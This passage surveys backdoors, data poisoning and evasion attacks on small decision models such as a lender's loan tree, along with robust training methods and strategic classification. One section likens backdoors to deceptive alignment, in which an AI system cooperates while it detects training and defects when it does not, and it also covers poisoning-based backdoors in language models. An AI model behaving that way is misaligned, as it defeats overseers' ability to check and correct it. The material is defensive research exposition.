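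Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for certain deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The key is a change that the attacker can add to any input while leaving the output almost the same. Nobody without the key can efficiently find two inputs related in this way, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of telling the backdoored network from an honest one. Both white-box constructions hide the key in many random numbers. A search for the optimal small tree needs no random numbers, and an auditor can compare each of the tree's few thresholds with the lender's records, so an attacker has far fewer ways to hide a backdoor.

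A lender who has to use a richer model may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, but this requires knowing how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives efficient methods for tasks in which the correct answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. These methods use a property called random self-reducibility. For example, if the score is a sum of points, the defender can add a random profile to the applicant's, score the combined profile, and subtract the score of the random one. Each of the two queries looks random, so neither is likely to hit the trigger.

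### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and his co-authors at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked on this problem because they were interested in deceptive alignment, where an advanced AI system might learn to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and stop cooperating when those signs are missing. The honest model corresponds to a system that always cooperates, the backdoored model to a deceptive one, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive system stops cooperating. The distribution D corresponds to the training data, in which such inputs are rare.

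ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* admits that the random trigger is a flaw in the analogy. A deceptive system would arise from ordinary training, and nothing would force it to work with a randomly chosen trigger. The paper concludes that the voting defence probably wouldn't carry over, since it relies on random samples missing the trigger. Training new models might also reproduce the deception.

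ARC is more hopeful about defences like the depth check, which examine how a model computed its answer. Such a defence might find the part of a network that detects whether the network is in training, if that part is active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. The depth check is one of very few such defences so far, and it requires a visible path through the tree. ARC also suggests using records of the training process. A defender who had the attacker's original key could easily catch even the obfuscated circuit.

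### False records in the training data

A fraud ring that can't edit the loan tree might be able to add false records to the lender's training data, which is called data poisoning. This can change the tree without creating an odd leaf. If the false records showed borrowers with debts of 42% repaying their loans, the learned threshold might move from 40% to 43%, and the new rule would look as sensible as the old one.

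An attacker who can influence a model only in this way can't use the cryptographic tricks described above. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on such examples installs the secret rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

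Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The success rates of the attack and the reconstruction rose together when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the secret amounted to solving a standard cryptographic problem. The result does not cover the contractor, who writes the tree himself. It also requires the defender to have examples of the trigger already, which a lender may not get until the fraud has been discovered.

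A lender can instead try to prove that false records could not have changed a particular decision. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, assume that an attacker contributed up to n training records, but nobody knows which. A decision is robust if removing any set of up to n records and retraining the tree would not change it.

Suppose the third leaf of the loan tree, for people with at least 24 months in their job, is based on the records of 40 past borrowers, of whom 24 repaid and 16 defaulted. If up to five records may be false, at least 19 genuine borrowers repaid and at most 16 defaulted, so the decision is still "approve". If up to nine may be false, there could be only 15 genuine repayments against 16 defaults, which would change the decision. The lender must also show that the algorithm would have chosen the same tests without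 the false records, or that any other tests it might have chosen would lead to the same decision.

Checking this by retraining soon becomes impossible. Drews and colleagues give an example with 13 training points and up to two removals, which requires training 92 trees. With 1,000 points and up to ten removals, the number is about 10^23. Their program, Antidote, works with ranges of counts instead. In the small example, the best split stays the same whichever two points are missing, and the share of white points in the relevant leaf stays between 71% and 100%, so the prediction is always "white". Antidote also saves time by building only the path that the input would take through the tree.

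In a test on 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, Antidote proved that 64 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the data, could not have changed the decision of a two-level tree for 38 of 100 test images. The proofs took about 13 minutes on average, and each covered more than 10^174 possible training sets. For one image, Antidote proved robustness to 192 poisoned examples in 90 seconds.

The other 62 images were not necessarily vulnerable, because Antidote uses conservative ranges and can fail to prove something true. A more serious limit is that it slows down sharply as trees get deeper. On a black-and-white version of the images, the average time rose from 0.5 seconds at depth two to 32 seconds at depth three and about 16 minutes at depth four. On greyscale images at depth three, every attempt timed out, even when only 0.05% of the data might be false. Debts and incomes in a lender's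 data also take many values, as shades of grey do, although a lender has far fewer features than the 784 pixels in each image. The proofs also cover only records that the attacker added, not honest ones he altered or deleted.

Attackers have efficient methods too. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) presents an attack that uses white-box access to estimate how much damage poisoning each training record would do. Changing one record often affects only part of a tree, so the attack retrains only that part, and it starts with the records that need the least computation to test. The paper also extends the attack to random forests and tests two representative defences, which reduced the damage but did not stop it.

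## Why relying on few features makes evasion cheap

A fraudster who can't alter the lender's model or its training data can change his own application. How much he has to change depends partly on how the model divides its points among the features. Suppose the model gives points for warning signs, and the lender investigates any application that scores 5 or more. The fraudster's application shows every warning sign and scores 10. If there are two signs worth 5 points each, he has to remove both, since removing one still leaves 5 points. If there are ten signs worth 1 point each, he has to remove six.

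The ten-sign system loses this advantage if the fraudster can shift every feature slightly. Suppose each sign is a number between 0 and 1, and he can lower every one by 0.1. The two-sign score falls by 0.5 twice and the ten-sign score falls by 0.1 ten times, so both drop from 10 to 9. Using few features is therefore a weakness against an attacker who makes a few large changes, but not necessarily against one who makes many small ones.

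### Matching the penalty to the attacker

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. How far an attacker can lower the score depends on the absolute values of the weights and on the limits on his changes.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest possible fall in the score | Two signs worth 5 | Ten signs worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes add up to at most 1 | Largest weight | 5 | 1 |
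| Straight-line distance of at most 1 | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Each change is at most 0.1 | 0.1 × sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Each way of measuring the attacker's changes has a dual norm, which is the most the score can move per unit of change. The dual norm is the largest weight when the changes are measured by their sum, and the sum of the weights when they are measured by the largest single change. For yes/no features, the sum of the changes is the number of features changed.

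Training algorithms usually add a penalty on the weights, called regularisation, to stop a classifier from fitting the noise in its training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for one common linear classifier this penalty does the same job as preparing for an attacker. A support vector machine (SVM) trains with the hinge loss, which is zero for a case that lies on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Suppose an adversary may disturb the training cases by a total of c, and the owner wants the weights that do best against the worst disturbance. Xu and his co-authors showed that the owner can find them by ignoring the adversary and minimising

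(hinge loss on the original cases) + c × (dual norm of the weights)

The proof assumes that no linear classifier gets every training case right. At least one case is therefore on the wrong side of the boundary, where the loss rises one for one as the score gets worse. An adversary who uses the whole budget, c, on that case raises the loss by c times the dual norm of the weights. Dividing the budget among cases can't raise it more, because no other case's loss can rise faster.

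The adversary in this theorem has one budget for the whole training set, whereas every fraudster can change his own application. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) analysed linear classifiers when the attacker may change each case by up to a fixed amount. It found that a penalty based on the dual norm can give significantly better accuracy and robustness than other penalties. The choice of penalty mattered more as the attacks grew and when training data were scarce. These results are for idealised, normally distributed data with very many features, so they support the rule in general but give little indication of how much a lender would gain.

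If an attacker can change only a few features, the owner should penalise the largest weight. Raising a smaller weight to that level doesn't increase the penalty, so a strong penalty tends to make all the weights nonzero and equal in size, which rules out a sparse model. If the attacker can instead shift every feature slightly, the owner should penalise the sum of the weights, which makes the model sparse by pushing many of them to zero.

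Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, propose a compromise called the octagonal penalty:

(1 − ρ) × (sum of the weights) + ρ × (largest weight)

The name comes from the case of two features, where all pairs of weights with the same penalty form an octagon. The owner chooses ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9, dropping a feature worth 1 point reduces the penalty by 0.1, while moving a point from the heaviest feature to a much lighter one reduces it by 0.9, so training will mostly even out the weights. With ρ = 0.1, the two reductions are swapped, and training will mostly drop features.

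The experiments compared several penalties on spam, using 200 words as features, and on malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. The attacker knew the whole classifier and tried to change as few features as possible. As the attacker changed more features, detection declined most slowly for the classifier that penalised only the largest weight, as the theory predicts. The octagonal penalty gave reasonable security with many more zero weights. On an image of a handwritten digit, where the attacker could make small changes to many pixels, an ordinary SVM resisted evasion better than either of these classifiers. Its penalty on the squared weights suits an attacker limited by straight-line distance.

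### The Android experiment

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues from the same research group measured the effect of even weights on a much larger dataset of 121,329 harmless Android apps and 5,615 malicious ones. They studied Drebin, a linear SVM that detects malicious apps from yes/no features such as the permissions an app requests. From more than a million features, they kept the 10,000 that best distinguished the two groups, and this hardly affected accuracy.

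They compared the standard SVM with two alternatives. One averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and half the features. The other, Sec-SVM, capped the size of every weight, which has essentially the same effect as penalising the largest weight. They chose the caps by testing each candidate both on ordinary apps and under simulated attack. In each of ten runs, they trained the classifiers on 30,000 apps and set aside another 30,000 for attackers who had to build a substitute classifier.

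The table shows how detection depended on the attacker's knowledge when the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps.

| What the attacker knows | Share of malware detected |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and leaves the malware unchanged | Above 96% for the averaged model, slightly lower for the standard and capped models |
| Nothing, but disguises the malware with a general-purpose tool | At least 90% for every model |
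| The features, and has a separate sample of apps | Falls, but more slowly than against better-informed attackers |
| Also the learning algorithm, so can train a substitute | Falls much more gradually for the capped model than for the others |
| Everything, including the weights | Falls to 60% after 2 changes for the standard model and 15 for the capped model |

An attacker with full knowledge thus had to make about seven times as many changes to do the same damage to the capped model. In the worst case, changing one feature moved the score by about 2.5 in the standard model, 1 in the averaged model and 0.5 in the capped model. The capped model detected only slightly less unaltered malware, but its score depended on thousands of features, so it could not be written out briefly. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity.

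They also admit that the capped model still performed unsatisfactorily against well-informed attackers. They suggest retraining often so that attackers' knowledge goes out of date, and they think an attacker is unlikely to learn the exact weights. But anyone can read the weights of a published scoring system, so the bottom row of the table applies to a lender that publishes its model.

Spreading weight evenly across features stops helping when an attacker can make enough changes. After many changes, the malware in the experiment had almost the same features as harmless apps, and no learning algorithm could have separated the two. The owner then needs features that are harder to alter, however the model weights them.

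### One flipped feature in a rule list

Rule lists have no weights to even out, but Hsu and colleagues proved that short ones are fragile too. Their theorem covers rule lists that use yes/no features and meet three conditions. The first rule must give a negative answer (for a lender, "refuse"). Every rule must give the answer that is correct for most of the training cases it catches. At least one possible input must reach the first rule that gives a positive answer.

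Let I be the position of the first approving rule, and l the largest number of conditions in any rule. If an attacker can flip l + I − 1 features in every case, the share of cases that the list gets wrong rises by at least

(n₊ − n̄₊) / n

where n is the number of cases, n₊ is the number that the list ought to approve, and n̄₊ is the number of those that a refusing rule catches before the first approving rule. If every rule has only one condition, a single flip per case is enough, however long the list is.

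The attack in the proof starts from a case that gets past all the early refusing rules. If the correct answer is "approve", the attacker makes the conditions of the first rule true, which takes at most l flips, and the list refuses. If the correct answer is "refuse", he makes the conditions of the first approving rule true, which also takes at most l flips. This may trigger some of the I − 1 earlier rules, and he may need one more flip to break each of those. With one condition per rule this can't happen, because the case has already failed every earlier condition and the attacker changes only the feature that the approving rule tests.

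For a list with two conditions per rule, whose third rule is the first to approve, the guarantee needs 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 flips. The loan list needs only one. Suppose the lender applies it to 1,000 past borrowers with these results:

| Rule | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more missed payments: refuse | 20 | 80 |
| Otherwise, debt at most 40% of income: approve | 710 | 50 |
| Otherwise, 24 months or more in the job: approve | 24 | 16 |
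| Otherwise: refuse | 34 | 66 |

The list misclassifies 20 + 50 + 16 + 34 = 120 borrowers, or 12%. Of the 788 who repaid, the opening rule catches 20, so the theorem guarantees that one flip per person can raise the error by at least 76.8 percentage points. The error actually rises 80 points, to 92%, because the attacker can get a wrong answer for all 900 people the opening rule does not catch.

That figure greatly overstates how many errors dishonest applicants would cause, because the theorem covers both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Of the 800 extra errors, 734 are good borrowers the list now refuses because somebody added missed payments to their records, which no applicant would do to himself. The other 66 are people who would default but now get a loan because they appear to have less debt.

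The theorem also treats every feature as equally hard to flip. Lowering debt from 41% to 40% of income counts as one flip, and so does lowering it from 90% to 40%. It also ignores that missed payments are harder to fake than debts. But the theorem leaves out the 80 defaulters whom the opening rule catches, even though some of them could also get a loan with one flip if they could erase their missed payments.

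Hsu and colleagues conclude that a rule list is unlikely to be robust unless one answer is much more common than the other. Lenders do face this fragility, but the share of bad applicants who could easily get approved is a more useful measure for them than the total error. The number of changes an applicant needs is roughly what Sun, Wang and Rudin call decision sparsity. When that number is one, an applicant can improve her outcome by actually making that change or by falsely claiming it.

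### When a small number of features is no weakness

Sparsity can be a good defence against small changes to every input feature. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, trained a linear SVM to tell handwritten threes from sevens with 98.2% accuracy. An attacker who could shift every pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, reduced this to 0%. The researchers then added a step that breaks each image down into simple patterns and keeps only the strongest 2% of them. With this step, accuracy under attack was only about 1 percentage point below the original if the attacker didn't know about the step, and about 4 points below if the attacker did.

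The step works because most of the attacker's small shifts fall on patterns that the classifier never receives. The step makes the input sparse but doesn't change the weights, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about small scoring systems. The same mechanism should apply to them, since a tree that reads three features out of fifty ignores any change to the other 47. But small changes to every feature are more natural in images than in loan applications, where somebody might check each false entry.

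How evenly a classifier's weights are spread is also a poor guide to how hard it is to evade. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained 200 linear spam filters and found almost no correlation between the evenness of their weights and the average number of words a spammer had to change. They suggest this is because evenness is measured without using the data. In the ten-sign fraud score, for example, the weights are perfectly even, but a fraudster who starts at 10 points has to remove six signs, while one who starts at 5 has to remove only one.

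This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Android experiment. The Android researchers compared training methods that produced very different weights, and used simulated attacks to choose the caps. The 200 spam filters may have differed much less in evenness, in which case other differences between them would have hidden its effect. Evenness can also mislead when attackers can change features in only one direction. In the earlier PDF test, attackers could only add keywords, and the octagonal penalty gave less even weights than the ordinary SVM but better security. A heavy weight on a suspicious keyword makes the weights less even, but it does no harm if attackers can't remove the keyword.

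Zhang and colleagues therefore measure security directly when they choose which features a model will use. Their method looks for the set of features that maximises

(accuracy without attack) + λ × (average number of changes needed to evade)

where λ sets the importance of security. One version starts with no features. At every step it tries adding each remaining feature in turn, retrains the classifier, simulates attacks on it, and keeps the feature that gives the best total. This takes much more computing than ordinary feature selection, but the owner has to do it only once, before using the model.

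They tested this version on spam, choosing between 100 and 400 words from a list of 500. Without an attack, it performed about as well as ordinary selection with the same number of words, but under attack it always detected significantly more spam. So two models of the same size can differ in how easy they are to evade, depending on which features they use. The protection was limited, though. A spammer who knew the selected words and could change 20 of them got through almost every time, even if he had to train a substitute for the filter.

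On PDF files, a version that started with all the features and removed them one at a time did better than ordinary selection in most cases, though its results varied more. This version mainly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files than in legitimate ones. Since attackers in this test could only add keywords, they couldn't reduce a malicious file's counts to match those of a legitimate file.

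The cost of changing each feature can matter more than the number of features. Xu and colleagues recommend fitting the penalty to disturbances that differ from feature to feature. If changing feature j by one unit costs the attacker c_j, the most he can take off a linear score per unit of money is the largest value of

|w_j| / c_j

The owner should then even out these ratios rather than the weights, so a feature that costs five times as much to fake can safely have five times the weight. Suppose that each of the two 5-point signs in the fraud score costs 500 to remove, because it comes from a credit bureau's file, and each of the ten 1-point signs costs 50, because the applicant fills it in. The sparse model is now safer, because evading the two-sign score costs 1,000 and evading the ten-sign score costs 300.

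It is hard to find features that are both informative and hard to fake. In the Android study, Demontis and colleagues also trained a capped model using only features that an attacker could add but not remove. It detected noticeably less malware than the other models even when nobody was attacking. They would give more weight to features that are harder to manipulate, but warn that a classifier's owners may struggle to identify these and may do better to assume that all features are equally easy to manipulate. A lender can identify them more easily than most owners can, because it knows which entries come from a credit bureau and which from the applicant.

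## Training trees that stay small and resist evasion

Even if a lender has to use features that applicants can alter, it can choose thresholds that are hard to cross. Ordinary learning algorithms put a threshold where it best separates past cases, even if many of those cases lie just beside it. Robust algorithms also consider which applicants could alter their features enough to cross it.

### Choosing a split with the attacker in mind

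Suppose the lender wants a tree with a single question and has records of ten past borrowers.

| Outcome | Debt as a share of income, and months in the job |
|---|---|
| Repaid | 36% and 30, 37% and 40, 38% and 48, 39% and 60, 44% and 12 |
| Defaulted | 38% and 50, 41% and 70, 42% and 6, 42% and 10, 43% and 14 |

Many algorithms rate a question by its Gini impurity, the chance that two borrowers drawn at random from the same side of the split had different outcomes. If a share p of the borrowers on one side repaid, that side's impurity is

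1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The algorithm averages the impurity of the two sides, weighting each by its number of borrowers, and picks the question with the lowest average. Here that question is whether debt is at most 40% of income. Four of the five borrowers within the limit repaid and four of the five above it defaulted, so the average impurity is 0.32.

Now suppose future defaulters can misstate their debt by up to 3 points and their time in the job by up to 6 months. For each question, a robust algorithm finds the defaulters who could cross the threshold and divides them between the two sides in the way that makes impurity highest. All five defaulters are within 3 points of the 40% debt threshold. If four of them count as having low debt, each side is half repayers and half defaulters, so the question doesn't separate the two groups. No defaulter is within 6 months of the 24-month job threshold,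 so the algorithm chooses the job question instead.

| Question | Impurity, honest records | Impurity, under attack | Correct decisions, honest records | Correct decisions, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at most 40%? | 0.32 | 0.50 | 8 | 4 |
| Debt at most 37%? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 7 | 6 |
| At least 24 months in the job? | 0.42 | 0.42 | 7 | 7 |

This choice depends on the assumptions about the attacker. If a false employment record can add any number of months, all five defaulters can pass the job question, which then produces only four correct decisions. The 37% debt limit is then the best of the three.

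### Greedy robust trees

In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed this method for attackers who can move any case, good or bad, by a fixed amount in each feature. Finding the exact worst case is hard in general, so their algorithm approximates it. For boosted trees, it tries only four possibilities: the cases near the threshold all stay where they are, all end up on the left, all end up on the right, or all swap sides.

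They trained single trees four or five levels deep on three small datasets. For each tree, they calculated the smallest change to an input that would fool it, averaged over the test cases it had classified correctly. Feature values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
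| Diabetes | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Radar signals | 92.9% | 98.6% | 0.096 | 0.358 |

Attackers had to make changes about three times as large, and the trees were no deeper. Accuracy fell by 6 points on the diabetes data but rose on the other two datasets. It may have risen because a threshold with few cases nearby is also less affected by random noise, though the gain on the radar data was only four of 70 test cases.

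Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, made the method more flexible with an algorithm called GROOT. The owner can state how far each feature can move and in which direction, and can specify that only bad applicants cheat, as in the example above. GROOT also finds the worst case with a formula instead of a search. The number of movable defaulters to count on the approved side is

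(G_a × (B_r + M) − B_a × G_r) / (G_a + G_r)

where G_a and G_r are the good borrowers approved and refused, B_a and B_r are the defaulters who can't cross, and M is the number who can. For the 40% debt limit this is (4 × 5 − 0) / 5 = 4, as above.

Vos and Verwer compared trees with at most 16 leaves on 14 datasets, against an attacker who could move every feature by up to 0.1. Average accuracy under attack was 77% for GROOT, 75% for Chen and colleagues' method, and 56% for ordinary trees. On a spam dataset, GROOT raised accuracy under attack from 34% to 87%. On two datasets ordinary trees did just as well, which Vos and Verwer attribute to features whose values lie more than 0.1 apart.

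On a sonar dataset, GROOT raised accuracy under attack from 5% to 43%. That is still worse than a tree with no splits, which always predicts the more common of the two classes and so is right at least half the time under any attack. Greedy algorithms like GROOT offer no guarantee about the tree as a whole.

### Searching for the best tree as a whole

An algorithm that searches every tree up to a given size for the one with the fewest errors under attack can't do worse than the tree with no questions on its training data, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new applicants. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) takes this approach and uses two greedy algorithms, GROOT and TREANT, as baselines. The search can take a very long time. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that 20 yes/no features allow about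 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four. An exact search is much more realistic with the lender's three features, if it considers only a few thresholds for each.

### Putting a price on each change

GROOT assumes that an attacker can change every feature to its limit at once, but a real applicant has limited money. TREANT lets the owner write rules for which features an attacker can change, by how much and at what price, and set the attacker's budget. The lender could price each point of hidden debt at 400 and a false employment record at 200. An applicant with a budget of 1,000 could then buy the false record and hide two points of debt.

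TREANT chooses splits that directly minimise the loss under attack. To do this, it works out all possible attacks in advance, which takes exponential time, and Vos and Verwer found it about 100 times slower than GROOT. Its average accuracy under attack was also 77%. However, to make the comparison fair, Vos and Verwer treated every change as equally hard for the attacker, so their experiment doesn't show how much an owner gains by using realistic estimates of how hard each change is.

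### Hardening many trees together

Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a boosted ensemble that distinguishes handwritten twos from sixes. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to fool the current ensemble, then added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, they trained the ensemble on more than 11 million altered images. Its error on ordinary images was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% before hardening.

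The hardened ensemble was much harder than the original to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool with smaller changes to many pixels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from the earliest trees, which were trained before most of the altered images existed and stay in the ensemble. Their robust splitting protects each tree from the start. On the same digits, with the same number of trees, it increased the smallest per-pixel change that fooled the ensemble from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%.

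Both hardened ensembles needed trees six levels deep instead of four. That allows up to 64 leaves in each of 1,000 trees, so the hardening doesn't help an owner who wants a readable model.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared eight ways of training ensembles, with attack sizes fitted to each dataset. On card fraud data, changes of only 0.00015 per feature reduced an ordinary forest's accuracy from 77% to 10%. Under the same attack, a forest of GROOT trees had 76% accuracy and took 2.5 seconds to train. A robust boosting method reached 78% but took 47 minutes. TREANT exceeded the 48-hour time limit on the three largest datasets.

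On German credit records, by contrast, the ordinary forest fell only from 73% to 70% under attack, and the best robust method held 72%. A lender should therefore measure how fragile its ordinary model is before adopting a robust one. According to the study, a model can also look robust because it gives nearly everyone the more common answer.

### Models that respond in only one direction

A model is monotone if improving any feature never turns an approval into a refusal. The loan tree is monotone because having fewer missed payments, less debt or more time in the job never counts against an applicant. Without this constraint, an algorithm might learn from the defaulter with 70 months in the job to refuse applicants who have been in their jobs for a very long time.

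Monotonicity makes attacks easy to analyse. If an attacker can move every feature by up to a fixed amount, the best attack on a refusal is to improve them all as far as possible, so running the model once on those values shows whether any such attack would succeed. An attacker who can only make features worse can't turn a refusal into an approval. But monotonicity alone doesn't stop an applicant from claiming less debt than she has.

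Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, combine monotonicity with a simple change to the training data. Their algorithm, BBM-RS, produces a scoring system:

1. It reverses features where necessary, so that higher values favour approval.
2. It lowers every feature of each good borrower by τ and raises every feature of each defaulter by τ.
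3. It repeatedly picks the question of the form "is this feature at least θ?" that best classifies the altered cases, changing the weight of each case between rounds. Each question is worth one point.
4. The finished score approves anyone who meets at least half of the conditions.

If the score approves a good borrower with her lowered record, it must also approve every record within τ of her true one, because all of those are at least as good as the lowered one. Similarly, if it refuses a defaulter even with a raised record, it must refuse every record within τ of the true one.

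### When the two classes are far apart

Whether a small, robust and accurate model exists depends on the data. Moshkovitz and colleagues call data r-separated if any two cases with different outcomes differ by at least 2r in some feature. If r-separated data has d features that run from −1 to 1, a tree of depth at most 6d/r can classify every training case correctly, even after small changes to the case. The proof divides each feature's range into steps of about r, which splits the space into cells that never contain cases with different outcomes.

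Such a tree is robust but can be large. For three features and r = 0.1, the bound allows a depth of 180. A better algorithm can't always avoid large trees either. For example, with 20 yes/no features, the correct answer might depend on whether the number of yeses is odd. The two classes are then as far apart as yes/no features allow, but a tree needs a size of more than 100,000 to get 60% of cases right, because knowing only a few of the features doesn't help predict the answer.

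A small model requires a stronger condition, a linear margin. This means that some set of weights, whose sizes add up to 1, gives every good borrower a total of at least γ and every defaulter a total of at most −γ. At least one single question must then classify about 1/2 + γ/2 of the cases correctly, however the algorithm weights them. Combining such questions gives a score with an error of at most ε, using a number of conditions proportional to

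(1/γ²) × log(1/ε)

The number of conditions the score needs does not depend on the number of features. Shifting the training data by τ = γ/2 leaves a margin of γ/2, so the method can also guarantee resistance to changes of up to γ/2 in every feature, but the score then needs about four times as many conditions. The guarantee covers only scoring systems. An ordinary greedy tree can also be small when there is a margin, but it may still be easy to evade.

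### What happens with real data

Moshkovitz and colleagues tested 13 datasets and found that eight were already r-separated, though some only barely. In the spam data, the closest two cases with different labels differed by only 0.00006. To separate the FICO credit data they had to remove 21% of the cases, and for the COMPAS data 32%, because people with the same recorded features had different outcomes. To get a linear margin, they had to remove 30% of the FICO cases and 35% of the COMPAS cases.

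The remaining margins ranged from 0.33 for the credit data to 0.000002 for the spam data. The factor 1/γ² is about 9 for credit and 250 billion for spam, so the guarantee is useless for spam. It also doesn't apply to the removed cases, although a lender still has to decide on those applicants.

BBM-RS also runs on unseparated data, but its guarantee doesn't apply there. The table compares it with an ordinary tree and a robust tree trained by the method of Chen and colleagues. Each cell gives the number of splits or terms, the accuracy, and the average input change needed to make the model misclassify cases it got right.

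| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Robust tree | BBM-RS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 20, 76%, 0.23 | 14, 79%, 0.31 | 10, 82%, 0.32 |
| Radar signals | 11, 89%, 0.15 | 9, 92%, 0.25 | 7, 86%, 0.28 |
| Spam | 154, 92%, 0.00 | 72, 87%, 0.04 | 6, 79%, 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 31, 74%, 0.08 | 28, 73%, 0.08 | 2, 65%, 0.15 |

The robust tree was smaller than the ordinary one on 11 of the 13 datasets, so robust training doesn't generally make a single tree harder to read. BBM-RS produced even smaller models, but they were sometimes much less accurate. On the diabetes data, its accuracy was 65%, no better than always predicting the more common class.

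On the credit data, the BBM-RS score, with 12 terms, was right 72% of the time, while trees with 31 and 60 splits were right 71% of the time. All the features were yes/no answers, and all three models split them halfway between 0 and 1, so each received the same robustness figure of 0.5. That figure is a poor measure of how hard the models are to evade, because a real applicant can only switch an answer between yes and no, not change it by a fraction.

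### Looking among the trees that already fit

A lender may not need a special training algorithm. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* examined the Rashomon sets of sparse decision trees on high-stakes tabular data, using seven measures of qualities such as robustness, fairness and privacy. The sets almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the leading methods designed for a given quality. As Hsu and colleagues point out, that work assessed each quality separately, so the most robust tree may not be the fairest.

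The lender could list every tree within two points of the best error, use the leaf-by-leaf check to count how many decisions survive an attack, and keep the tree with the highest count. Exact algorithms for listing these trees need time and memory that grow exponentially with depth and the number of features. PRAXIS, the algorithm of Heile and colleagues, finds nearly all of them and runs orders of magnitude faster. Both approaches work with yes/no features, so the owner has to choose the candidate thresholds first. For example, if the only debt question is "at most 40%", the search can't find a tree that uses the safer limit of 37%.

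This result is compatible with Hsu and colleagues' theorem that short rule lists are usually fragile. A tree can be as robust as any the best specialised methods produce and still be easy to evade, because a more robust tree may not be possible with the data.

Among the ten borrowers, the defaulter with debts of 43% and 14 months in the job can copy the record of the repayer with 44% and 12 months, and the defaulter with 38% and 50 months can copy that of the repayer with 38% and 48 months. Any classifier, however large, gets at least one person in each pair wrong, so the data allow at most eight correct decisions out of ten under attack. Under attack, the ordinary question gets four right and the robust one gets seven.

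To get the eighth, a classifier would have to approve someone with 39% debt and 60 months in the job but refuse someone with the same debt and 64 months, which few lenders could defend. Robust training therefore recovers nearly everything the ordinary algorithm lost by placing its threshold among a crowd of borrowers, without adding a question. The two unavoidable errors come from borrowers whose records are too similar. To prevent them, the lender would need a new feature that distinguishes these borrowers or checks that make the existing features harder to misstate.

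## What people do when a decision rule is published

Once the loan tree is public, an applicant with debts at 43% of income and 10 months in her job knows that 1,200 less debt would get her the loan. She can pay that much off or move it into her brother's name until the lender decides. Either way, her recorded debt falls to 40% of income and she qualifies for the loan. Paying the debt off lowers her monthly instalments, which makes the new loan easier to afford, but if her brother is only holding it for her, she still has to pay him back and is as likely to default as before.

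Moving the debt is gaming, but gaming doesn't require lying. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, give the example of people holding several credit cards to raise their score under a bank's rule, although the cards are unrelated to the chance of repayment. An applicant who turns down a better-paid job to complete 24 months in her current one has a truthful record, but she is probably a worse risk than if she had moved.

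### When a change is worth its cost

The study of such responses is known as strategic classification. In its basic model, which Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, the lender publishes a rule f, and each applicant then picks the record u that maximises

f(u) − c(x, u)

where x is her real record, c(x, u) is the cost of changing x to u, and f is 1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. An approval is therefore worth 2 more than a refusal, and she changes her record only if the cheapest change that gets her approved costs less than that.

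Suppose a loan is worth 1,000 to every applicant and hiding each point of debt costs 400. The lender confirms job records with employers, so applicants can't fake them. An applicant with 10 months in her job and debts at 42% pays 800 to hide two points and gains 200. An applicant at 43% would have to pay 1,200, so she hides nothing. In effect, the published limit of 40% has become 42.5%.

A lender that expects this can publish a limit of 37.5% instead. Applicants whose real debts are between 37.5% and 40% will then hide the difference, those above 40% will find it too expensive, and the lender will approve the people it meant to approve. But someone with debts at 39% now has to spend 600 to get a loan she already deserved, and if she is honest about her debts, the lender refuses her. With one feature, the lender can work out the right limit by hand. In general, finding even a nearly optimal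 rule is NP-hard, though Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for some cost functions.

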